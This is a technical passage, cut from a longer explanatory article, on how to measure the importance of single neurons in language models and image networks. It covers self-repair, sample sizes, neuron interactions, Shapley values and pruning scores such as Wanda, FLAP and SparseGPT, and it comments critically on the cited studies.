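Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score but lowered it less once it had fallen.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. In their worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so self-repair makes up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. For some tokens there was almost none, and for others the model did better without the head.

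Rushing and Nanda traced some of a model's compensation for a removed attention head to rescaling. Language models rescale their internal state to a standard size before the final step. Removing a head usually makes that state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, including other evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

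Another part came from a small number of "erasure" neurons, which partly cancel what earlier units write. Suppose a unit adds x to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the unit also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x rather than x.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the opposition seen in self-repair is already there before anything is removed, so self-repair isn't a reaction to the removal. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated "true" from "false". The researchers then reduced this signal in steps, past zero until it was reversed, and measured how much other units contributed to the verdict at each step.

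The contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were "counterweights", which oppose the signal and do so less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switches on only when the main unit fails would have produced a flat line followed by a jump.

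If a neuron outputs 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, the midpoint, 5, indicates neither. Changing the output from 6 to 4 on a true statement fully reverses the signal. Zero is five times as far from the midpoint as 4 is, so zeroing the neuron on a true statement sends a "false" signal at five times the normal strength. On a false statement, zeroing strengthens the correct signal by the same factor. The size of this overshoot depends on the neuron's values on each pair of statements, so the strength of the intervention varies from pair to pair.

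The evidence for standing opposition is good on this one task, but the claim to have found the single mechanism behind self-repair seems too strong. Ahmad and colleagues measured the verdict at a single token and chose units whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, whereas Rushing and Nanda found noisy and irregular results on general text. The two papers' findings on rescaling also differ. It explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

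Whatever the mechanism, ablation understates what a unit normally does. The lower figure still seems right for predicting the damage from removing one unit from an otherwise intact model. In the erasure example, deleting the unit loses 0.3x, not x, because the later neuron then erases less. But the lower figure doesn't show which unit supplies the answer in ordinary use, and it no longer predicts the damage if the later neuron is deleted too.

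Self-repair reduces the measured importance of some units by a larger share than others, so it can change the ranking. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is very unevenly spread, so even a large percentage cut rarely moves the most important units out of the top ranks. Units near a cutoff are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it.

### How many tokens a comparison takes

All of these figures are averages over a sample of text, and single-neuron effects are small. Suppose two neurons' true effects on the loss differ by 0.001, and the difference between their effects has a standard deviation of 0.05 from token to token. Over n independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05/√n. To separate the neurons at about two standard errors (1.96, the usual 95% threshold), n must be at least

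(1.96 × 0.05 / 0.001)² = 98² ≈ 9,600 tokens.

Even the estimate of 9,600 tokens is optimistic. If the real difference is 0.001, the measured difference is as likely to come out below that as above it, so the test would detect it only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 19,600 tokens. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 0.0001 even half the time takes 960,000.

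Tokens from the same document aren't independent, either. If each document supplies 1,000 tokens, and the differences on any two of them have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average is about 11 times as large as it would be with independent tokens, so the number of tokens needed rises from 9,600 to roughly 106,000.

Neurons that matter only rarely are even harder to measure. If switching off a neuron does damage of 0.5 on one token in 500, its average effect is 0.001, but a sample of 500 tokens has a 37% chance of including none of the tokens where it matters. The neuron would then look useless, and the sample would contain no evidence that the estimate was wrong.

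The interference-weight study from the Transformer Circuits Thread used a billion tokens to estimate the average helpfulness of each sampled weight. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and the effect can change sign between batches of 16,384 tokens even for weights that are clearly helpful overall.

### Comparing hundreds of thousands of neurons at once

A 95% threshold is meant for a single comparison. If none of the 250,880 neurons had any effect, testing each one at that level would still flag about 12,500 of them.

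The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 5.2 standard errors. If a neuron's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, distinguishing an average effect of 0.001 from zero then takes about 67,600 independent tokens instead of 9,600. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged units. Ahmad and colleagues used it with a 5% limit to identify their 68 units.

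Neither correction fixes the ranking, because neurons can reach the top of a long list through chance error as well as through large effects. With 9,600 tokens, the standard error is about 0.0005. If 250,880 neurons had no effect and their errors were independent, the highest measured damage would still be around 0.0023, more than twice the difference the sample was supposed to detect. Some single-neuron effects are also smaller than the rounding error in the model's arithmetic.

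A practical compromise is to screen every neuron on a modest sample, then measure the highest-ranked ones again on fresh text, so that chance results in the first sample don't inflate their final scores. Screening all 250,880 neurons on 9,600 tokens each takes about 2.4 billion tokens, and measuring the top thousand on another million tokens each adds 1 billion. This is far less than the 66 billion tokens for the full procedure, and it gives much better estimates for the top neurons. It does little to improve the bottom of the ranking, where many neurons may have effects too close to zero to rank.

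## Neurons that back each other up or cancel out

Switching neurons off one at a time measures the importance of each while all the others are still working. Pruning removes thousands of neurons together, and the total damage can be much larger or much smaller than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

### A model with a spare part

An example model has three units, A, B and C, which are unrelated to the neurons in the earlier toy network. It scores 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.4 if C is present. A and B do the same job, and the model needs only one of them.

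| Units removed | Score left | Damage | Sum of the single damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Someone who has to remove two units and relies on the single-removal results will choose A and B, because removing either one alone loses nothing. Removing both loses 0.6, whereas removing C and either A or B loses 0.4.

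A pair's interaction is the damage from removing both neurons minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone. For A and B this is +0.6, so they back each other up. Self-repair also makes the interaction positive. Neurons that cancel out have a negative interaction. For example, two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 contribute nothing together. When their activation is 1, removing either one causes an error of 5, but removing both causes none, so the interaction is −10. Removing neurons one at a time therefore makes backups look unimportant and cancelling neurons look important.

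Language models have too many neurons to measure every interaction directly. The earlier example of 250,880 neurons has about 31 billion pairs, and measuring every pair would still miss a function shared among three neurons.

### Sharing out the credit

In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a network, the method accounts for what each unit does when others are missing. It starts with no units, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much each one raises the score. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

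In the three-unit model, A adds 0.6 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. A comes before B in half of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.3, and so is B's. C always adds 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

The general formula for unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of units that leaves out i. V(S) is the score with only the units in S present, |S| is the number of units in S, and n is the total number of units. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S arrive before i. For A, the terms are

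- S empty: 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2
- S = {B}: 1/6 × 0 = 0
- S = {C}: 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1
- S = {B, C}: 1/3 × 0 = 0

which add up to 0.3.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, give four conditions that only this formula meets:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score of the whole network (strictly, to its gain over a network with every unit removed).
- **Symmetry:** units that add the same amount to every set have equal values.
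- **Dummy player:** a unit that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two scores, such as one for addition and one for subtraction, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each.

These conditions define a fair division, but a fair share is a poor guide to what to cut. A and B have the two lowest Shapley values, so choosing by Shapley value gives the same wrong pair as the single removals did.

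A different formula wouldn't help if it still gave interchangeable units equal scores. If A and B both score below C, the ranking gives the correct single unit to remove but the wrong pair. If C scores lowest, the ranking gives the correct pair, but removing only one unit loses 0.4, when removing A or B instead would lose nothing. Removing A, then C, then B is best at every cutoff, but that order puts two interchangeable units at opposite ends of the list.

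### Estimating Shapley values from random orders

Even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers usually average over a random sample of orders. In the example, A contributes 0.6 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish A's value of 0.3 from C's 0.4.

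This is still far too slow for a language model's neurons. One order takes about as many evaluations as removing every neuron once, or more than a week by the earlier estimate, so a thousand orders would take about 21 years.

Ghorbani and Zou developed Neuron Shapley in 2020 to make such estimates affordable for image networks. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, build on their approach. What they call neurons are convolutional filters, each of which looks for one pattern across a whole image and produces a grid of activations. Besides sampling random orders, they take two shortcuts:

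- **Truncation** skips the early part of each order, when so few filters are present that the network barely works. This often cuts the work by close to a factor of ten.
- **Adaptive sampling** stops measuring a filter once its confidence interval is clear of the cutoff for the top k, so that the remaining effort goes to the borderline filters.

Truncation can change the estimates because it skips contributions made when the network is nearly empty, which is when a backup unit matters. Suppose we skip every contribution a unit makes while the score is 0.5 or less, and leave it out of the average, as Vahedifar and colleagues' algorithm does. In the three-unit model, A's only remaining contributions are those it makes after B has been added, and they are all zero. The estimates become 0, 0 and 0.4, the same as from removing one unit at a time. The bias should be smaller in a large network with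 a low threshold, but it affects the units that Shapley values are supposed to measure better than single removals do.

Vahedifar and colleagues use the values to help an image network learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. After each task, they freeze the highest-ranked filters and keep training the rest. With the ImageNet-1k dataset split into 10 tasks, average accuracy was 41.3%, and with 50 tasks it was 25.6%. A competing method that stores 20,000 old images reached 40.2% and 24.5%. These results are only indirect evidence that the ranking is accurate, since they also depend on how well freezing works.

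### What multi-perturbation analysis found

Dixit and colleagues tested the rankings from their version, multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis, by removing many units at once. In one test, they removed the 40 neurons with the highest values from digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. Accuracy fell to chance level in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but networks trained without the penalty still got 50% right. The penalty concentrates the work in a few neurons, whereas without it the other 160 can do a good part of the classification. How much neurons back each other up therefore depends on how the network was trained, and this alone can make the same ranking method look more or less successful.

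They also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each of the 32 layers has eight alternative blocks called experts and uses two of them for each token. They estimated values for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, on tasks in arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. This took just under nine days on one graphics card, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits. They then removed experts based on their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, where it normally scores about 65%.

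| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slight rise |
| The 5 lowest | Down 4 points on average |
| The 70 lowest | Down 14 points |
| One high-ranked expert | About the same drop as for the 70 lowest |
| The 40 highest | Down to zero |

The ranking clearly separates experts that matter from experts that mostly don't, but it is less clear whether it reveals anything about redundancy. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing all seven others in that layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues suggest that this indicates redundant experts, but the seven look more like experts that these tasks hardly use. If they had been backups for the important one, removing it should have done less harm.

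The paper does acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal whether two units overlap, and proposes analysing pairs for that purpose.

### Bonsai: fitting a line to random sub-models

Bonsai, the forward-only pruning method from Kolawole and colleagues, also measures units in combination, but needs far fewer runs. It ranks attention heads and feed-forward neurons together, and works in rounds:

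1. Compute a cheap proxy score for every unit from recorded activations, with or without the weights.
2. Protect the units with the higher scores. If the round is to remove a fraction p of the model, only the lowest-scoring 2p in each layer are candidates.
3. Draw a random mask that switches off half of the candidates, sparing those with higher proxy scores more often. Use the opposite mask as well, which switches off the other half.
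4. Zero the outputs of the masked units, run the resulting sub-model forward on a small sample of text, and record its performance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the planned number of sub-models, then fit a linear regression that predicts performance from which units are present.
6. Remove the units with the lowest coefficients and start the next round with fresh proxy scores.

The regression finds the coefficients β that minimise the average of (U − Σβᵢ)² plus a penalty on large coefficients, where U is a sub-model's performance and the sum covers the units it keeps. The penalty is necessary because Kolawole and colleagues had about 70,000 candidate units in each round, each with its own coefficient, but measured at most 1,000 sub-models. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit so few measurements perfectly, and the penalty selects one with small values. A single unit's coefficient therefore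 means very little, even if using the coefficients to remove many units at once works well.

Testing units in combination does seem to work. Kolawole and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-2-7B without retraining. With 50 sub-models, the pruned model was too damaged for its perplexity to be computed. With 200 it was 61.6, and with 1,000 it was 22.1, still far above the intact model's 5.1. In the 200-sub-model version, leaving out the regression raised perplexity to 146.6, and pruning by the proxy scores alone raised it to 405.7. Most of that improvement comes from testing units in combination.

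A linear fit cannot represent "A or B". Fitted to all eight possible versions of the three-unit model, with a constant term, it gives coefficients of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same as the Shapley values. It predicts 0.55 for C alone, where the true score is 0.4, and 0.45 for A alone, where the true score is 0.6. Adding a term of −0.6 for versions that contain both A and B would make the fit exact. But 70,000 units have about 2.45 billion pairs, and a thousand measurements cannot determine that many terms.

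Removing units in rounds partly corrects this. If the first round removes only A, B's coefficient in the second round is 0.6 and C's is 0.4, so that round correctly removes C. The rounds have to be small enough that no single round removes both a unit and its backup.

### Ranking again after every removal

The extreme version of this is to recompute the ranking after each removal. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, compared this with a fixed ranking in digit classifiers with 100 neurons. When they ranked the neurons only once, by the measured effect of removing each one alone, the error began to rise with the first removals. When they remeasured every remaining neuron after each removal, they could remove almost 60% of the neurons from a network with one hidden layer, and up to 40% from one with two, without a major loss in performance.

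For 100 neurons, this takes at most 5,050 passes over the data. For the language model with 250,880 neurons, it would take about 31 billion.

Re-ranking works for backups because a backup neuron becomes important once its partner is removed. It is much less suited to neurons that cancel out. In another of the 2017 experiments, on a 20-neuron network that computes the cosine function, following a gradient-based ranking led to several bad removals in a row, and the error rose sharply. After the sixth removal, the error returned to zero. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the removed neurons had been cancelling one another. A procedure that always removes the neuron whose loss does the least harm would be unlikely to find such a group, because removing the first member raises the error.

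### Joint effects in language models

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case of neurons backing each other up. It identifies four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models and masks every combination of them. Masking one, two or three caused mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

The choice of measure could explain part of that contrast. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so effects that add up in the loss multiply in perplexity. If masking all four neurons raises perplexity 100,000-fold, and each adds equally to the loss, masking one would raise perplexity about 18-fold and masking three about 5,600-fold. Neither increase is mild, so the neurons do seem to back each other up.

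Shapley values handle this case better than single removals. If a model collapses only when all four neurons are missing, each neuron gets a quarter of the credit, because it is the first of the four to be added in a quarter of the possible orders. Random masking can detect the collapse only when a mask removes all four. Masks that switch off half of all neurons do this about once in 16 tries, but masks that switch off 1% do it about once in 100 million.

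Testing every subset of neurons becomes possible when a faster method has narrowed the search to a handful. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for groups of seven to nine neurons tied to particular behaviours, such as adding a plural "s". A group of nine has 512 subsets. For each subset, the study keeps only the chosen neurons and some "always on" neurons, then measures how far the predictions move from those of the intact model, averaged over 100 prompts. In the plural group, the study singles out subsets that keep two particular neurons together, one in each of the model's first two layers. A separate importance score for each neuron could not express the requirement that these two be kept together.

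Factual recall also seems to involve many neurons at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until many of its neurons have been changed. Most of those neurons stand for concepts connected with the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several paths. A single neuron can also help recall different facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

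On this evidence, removing one neuron at a time would miss most of the neurons behind a fact. But having to change many neurons before the answer becomes wrong does not prove that they back each other up. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, which leads the runner-up by 6.5. Removing any six leaves the answer right, and removing a seventh makes it wrong, even though the effects on the score simply add up. Distinguishing this case from real backup requires recording how the score changes with each removal, because right and wrong answers alone look the same in both.

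### Are single-neuron effects too small to measure?

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, argues that importance cannot be measured for single neurons. Mishra removed neurons in groups of different sizes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons, and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning about school mathematics problems.

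For single neurons, the median change was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. To check how much of this could be rounding error, Mishra also made a sham change to the model, about as small as the rounding in its arithmetic. That gave a noise floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, roughly four times the median change for single neurons.

The scores became repeatable only for large groups. The right-hand column of the table shows the repeatability expected if the neurons' effects were independent and added up perfectly, and if measurements were equally noisy at every group size. The formula is Gs/(Gs + 1), where G is the group size and s is the variance of single-neuron effects divided by the variance of the noise. Setting s to 0.036 matches the result for groups of 100.

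| Neurons per group | Measured split-half agreement | Expected if effects simply add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.366 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.367 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.78 |

The fit is rough, and the negative figure for groups of three suggests that the measurements are imprecise. Still, agreement would rise in roughly this way even if the neurons didn't interact, because larger groups have larger effects relative to the same noise.

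To argue that neurons interact, Mishra compared the effect of removing a group of 100 neurons at once with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone. The sum was negative for all 50 groups tested, which would suggest that removing any of these groups lowers the loss. But removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them, and the group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra attributes this to the neurons' effects canceling out.

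"Cancellation" is an odd name for this pattern. If some neurons helped, others harmed, and their effects simply added, the signed sum would already include the cancelling and would match the group's effect. But removing the group did more damage than the single effects add up to. The same happens with A and B, which back each other up, and the opposite happens with the neurons with weights of 5 and −5. Backup alone can explain single effects near zero, but not sums that are negative every time.

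A shared measurement error could produce negative sums. If rounding made the intact model's loss too high by 0.00001, each individual effect would come out too low by that amount. A sum of 100 effects would then be too low by 0.001, while the effect measured for the group as a whole would be too low by only 0.00001. Independent random errors are an implausible explanation, because the chance that they would make all 50 sums negative is about one in 10¹⁵.

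It is also unclear whether Mishra measured the single effects in the sums by ablation or estimated them with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of an ablation. Mishra describes ablating neurons in the experiment, which suggests that the median effect, the split-half figures and the group effects come from real removals. But Mishra also writes that the neuron scores came from attribution patching, and that these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation. If the single effects also came from attribution patching, some of the disagreement in sign may be approximation error. Gradient estimates leave out the curvature of the loss, which led to a large underestimate for neuron A in the earlier toy network.

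The neuron scores were too noisy to rank individual neurons, but they could still pick out a few thousand that mattered. When Mishra removed the 1% of neurons with the highest scores, the loss rose by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085.

Mishra recommends scoring groups of at least 100 neurons. These scores are repeatable, but an engineer can't tell from a random group's score which of its neurons to keep. The claim that single-neuron importance is ill-posed under any method seems too strong, because the noise floor depends partly on the arithmetic. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Repeating the single removals in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether the sums are still negative with much less rounding error.

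## Scores computed from weights and recorded activations

Proxy scores avoid the many passes needed to test the effect of removing neurons one at a time. Most estimate how much a layer's output would change without a unit, on the assumption that a bigger change means more damage to the model.

### Pieces of one quantity

A feed-forward block multiplies each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights and adds up the results:

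y = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Here hᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is its vector of outgoing weights. Zeroing neuron i changes the layer's output y by exactly −hᵢwᵢ. The average squared size of that change is

E[hᵢ²] · ‖wᵢ‖²

where E means the average over the calibration set and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector. E[hᵢ²] is the square of the neuron's mean activation plus the variance of its activation. Most proxy scores for neurons are this quantity with something left out.

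**Weight magnitude** uses only the weights, so it needs no data. Ranking neurons by ‖wᵢ‖ gives the right order of changes in y if all neurons have the same average squared activation, which is far from true in large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) report in *SparseGPT* that when they removed the smallest individual weights from a 175-billion-parameter model, it kept its accuracy only until 10% of the weights were removed, and it collapsed beyond 30%.

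**Mean activation**, usually the average of |hᵢ| over tokens, leaves out the outgoing weights. It ranks neurons correctly if all outgoing vectors have the same length and the mean rises and falls with E[hᵢ²]. The second condition can easily fail. If one neuron outputs 0.5 on every token, and another outputs 10 on one token in 100 and 0 otherwise, the first has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.1) but the second has the higher mean square (1 against 0.25). In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) found that a simple sum of activations was not always the best choice, and compared the mean absolute value, the root of the summed squares, and the variance.

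The **share of zero activations** was developed for image classifiers. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) count how often each neuron outputs exactly 0 and remove the neurons with the highest shares. Removing a neuron that outputs 0 on every input doesn't change the network's output. For the other neurons, the ranking is right only if they all have equally large effects when they fire. In VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, 631 neurons output 0 more than 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues alternated between trimming and retraining until the network was 2.59 times smaller and slightly more accurate than the original. The score is of little use for language models with smooth activation functions, because their neurons almost never output exactly 0.

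**Activation times outgoing weight norm** keeps both factors. The version in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* multiplies the mean activation, with its sign, by the outgoing vector and takes the length of the result:

‖h̄ᵢwᵢ‖ = |h̄ᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖

Averaging signed outputs is risky because neurons in current language models can output negative numbers. A neuron that outputs 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half scores 0, even though zeroing it changes the layer's output on every token. *TENP* (2026) avoids this by measuring the length of the neuron's contribution on each token and then averaging the lengths. If it took the root mean square instead, the score would equal the root-mean-square size of the change in y when the neuron is zeroed.

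**FLAP** (Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning) keeps the variance and drops the mean. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, score a neuron by

Sᵢ = Var(hᵢ) · ‖wᵢ‖²

When FLAP removes a neuron, it adds the neuron's average contribution, h̄ᵢwᵢ, to the layer's output as a bias. A neuron that outputs 5 on every token has a score of 0, which is correct because the bias replaces it perfectly. If FLAP removes only one neuron, that neuron's score is exactly proportional to the average squared error in the layer's output.

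FLAP and the signed-mean score therefore measure different parts of the same quantity. The signed mean measures the part that a bias can replace, and FLAP measures the rest. This makes the signed mean a poor way to choose what to cut for an engineer who plans to keep a bias.

The earlier toy network, with neurons A, B and C and two inputs, shows how far apart the scores can be:

| Score or measurement | A | B | C |
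|---|---|---|---|
| Size of incoming weights | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Mean activation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of zero activations | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean activation × size of outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| FLAP | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Measured damage, set to 0 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Measured damage, set to its mean | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |

Mean activation gives all three neurons the same score. The share of zeros ranks B as the most important because B never outputs 0, but removing B lowers the loss. FLAP correctly gives B a score of 0, since B outputs 1 on both inputs. But it ranks C above A, even though replacing A with its mean does more than twice as much damage as replacing C with its mean.

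### Wanda, and what happens when several weights go

The same reasoning works for a single weight. A weight w that connects an input x to a neuron adds wx to the neuron's sum, so removing it changes the sum by −wx. The average squared error is

E[(wx)²] = w² · E[x²]

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to rank weights, in a method called Wanda (short for "weights and activations"). A weight's score is |w| · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all calibration tokens. With T tokens, ‖x‖² = T · E[x²], so the score is the square root of the error, w² · E[x²], multiplied by √T. Because √T is the same for every weight, Wanda ranks weights exactly by the error that removing each one alone would cause in the neuron's sum.

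Suppose a neuron has a weight of 3 on an input with a norm of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 on an input with a norm of 2. Ranking by magnitude removes the 0.5. The Wanda scores are 0.3 for the larger weight and 1.0 for the smaller one, so Wanda removes the 3. Removing the 3 causes a summed squared error of 0.09, and removing the 0.5 causes an error of 1, about eleven times as much. Such differences are common in large language models, where a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest, as Sun and colleagues note.

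Removing two weights brings in a cross term:

E[(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)²] = w₁²E[x₁²] + w₂²E[x₂²] + 2w₁w₂E[x₁x₂]

Wanda leaves out the interaction between the two weights. If the two inputs are always equal and the weights are 1 and −1, both weights have the same score, and removing either one causes an error of E[x²]. Removing both causes no error because their contributions cancel. If both weights are 1, removing both causes an error of 4E[x²], twice the sum of the separate errors.

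The cross term can be nonzero even when two inputs vary independently. If both average 1, for example, E[x₁x₂] is 1. FLAP is safer in this respect because it measures activations relative to their means, which makes its errors additive whenever the activations are uncorrelated.

Sun and colleagues compare only weights that feed the same neuron and remove the same percentage from each neuron. They prune the layers from first to last and recompute the inputs after each one, so scores in later layers reflect the cuts already made. An older paper, *Neural Network Relief* (Dekhovich, Sluiter and colleagues, 2021), uses nearly the same score for small image classifiers. It averages |wx| for each connection and divides by the total for the receiving neuron, including its bias. For each neuron, it then keeps the connections with the largest shares until those shares add up to a threshold, such as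 95%. A neuron that depends on a few strong inputs therefore loses more connections than one that depends on many weak ones.

### How SparseGPT uses the cross terms

SparseGPT, which came out a few months before Wanda, keeps the cross terms and also repairs some of the damage. It starts from a matrix H that contains the sum of xⱼxₖ over the calibration tokens for every pair of inputs. When weight m goes, the other weights can change to make up for it. Frantar and Alistarh use a classical formula for the error that remains after the best possible adjustment:

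εₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

The formula uses second derivatives but needs no backward pass. A linear layer's squared error is quadratic in its weights, so the second derivatives are the input products in H, multiplied by a constant.

For example, suppose two inputs each have an average square of 1 and their product averages r. Removing w₁ and changing w₂ to w₂ + r·w₁ leaves an error of w₁²(1 − r²). If r is 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the error, because the second input can replace most of the first. If the weights are 1 and −1 and r is close to 1, the adjusted second weight is nearly 0. SparseGPT's adjustment therefore shows that both weights can be removed, which Wanda's scores can't show.

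If r is 0, the error is w₁², as in Wanda. Sun and colleagues show that, in general, dropping the off-diagonal entries of H and the small constant that keeps the matrix invertible turns SparseGPT's score into the square of Wanda's.

Wanda scores a weight by the error from removing it while the other weights stay fixed, whereas SparseGPT scores it by the error that remains after the other weights are adjusted to compensate. A weight can therefore score high with Wanda and very low with SparseGPT, so a weight with a low SparseGPT score may still be important to the trained network.

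SparseGPT doesn't really produce a fixed ranking either. It works through a weight matrix from left to right, chooses which weights to remove 128 columns at a time, and adjusts only weights further to the right. A later weight's score therefore depends on the earlier removals and on the order in which the columns are stored. Finding the exact best set of weights is not feasible for large layers, so some shortcut is necessary. SparseGPT can prune a 175-billion-parameter model in under 4.5 hours, but Sun and colleagues report that computing Wanda's scores can be 300 times faster because Wanda doesn't have to invert a matrix.

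### Which scores survive rescaling

The scaling symmetry multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divides its outgoing weights by c. It doesn't change the damage from removing the neuron, so a sensible importance score shouldn't change either.

| Score | After rescaling the neuron by c |
|---|---|
| Size of incoming weights | Multiplied by c |
| Size of outgoing weights | Divided by c |
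| Mean activation | Multiplied by c |
| Share of zero activations | Unchanged |
| Activation × outgoing weight norm | Unchanged |
| FLAP | Unchanged |
| Wanda, for the neuron's incoming weights | Multiplied by c |
| Wanda, for the neuron's outgoing weights | Unchanged |
| Dekhovich and colleagues' share of the total | Unchanged |

Rescaling neuron A in the toy network by 10 would raise its mean activation from 1 to 10, far above those of B and C, but its activation times outgoing weight would still be 1.

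Rescaling a neuron doesn't change how Wanda ranks the weights that feed it, because all of their scores are multiplied by the same number. But rescaling can give those scores any total, so the totals can't be reliably compared across neurons. Adding up the scores of a neuron's outgoing weights avoids this problem, because the result amounts to activation times outgoing weight size, which rescaling doesn't change. The choice matters because researchers also use Wanda for whole neurons. An and colleagues adapted it under the name Wanda-sp to compare it with FLAP, and *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses both as starting points for its own method.

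Rescaling may also help explain why Sun and colleagues got better results from comparing weights within each neuron than across a whole layer. It can't be the full explanation, because the same argument applies to image classifiers, where they found no such advantage.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a score measures importance well. For example, the share of a neuron's activations that are zero passes, but it ignores how large the neuron's effect is when it fires.

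Scores that fail the rescaling test can still be useful, because many training recipes push a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards the same size. They do this by adding a penalty on squared weights. For a neuron with incoming weights of size a and outgoing weights of size b, multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the penalty to c²a² + b²/c², which is smallest when the rescaled weights are equal in size. Neurons with large incoming weights, which tend to have large activations, will then have large outgoing weights too, so mean activation should give roughly the same order as the full product. This is only a tendency, and anyone who can read the outgoing weights can include them with almost no extra computation.

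### What later layers do with the output

Every score so far measures a neuron's effect on its own layer, either on the layer's output or on the sum inside a single neuron. None accounts for how that effect carries through the rest of the network. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) explicitly treats the change in the layer's output as a local substitute for the effect on the final output, which takes more computation to measure.

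In the toy network, this omission explains FLAP's mistake about A and C. Replacing C with its mean changes the score z by 1.5 on each input, while replacing A with its mean changes it by only 1, so FLAP is right about the size of the changes. But equal changes in z can affect the loss differently. Replacing A lowers z on the first input, where the model is less sure of the right answer, and raises z on the second, where the increase reduces the loss only slightly. Replacing C raises z on the first input and lowers it on the second, so much of the increase in loss on the second is offset by a decrease on the first.

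A gradient-based score shows exactly which factor is missing. Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS*, rank neurons in two ways, by mean activation and by "impact", which is the average size of the activation multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. If s is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a neuron's impact on one token is

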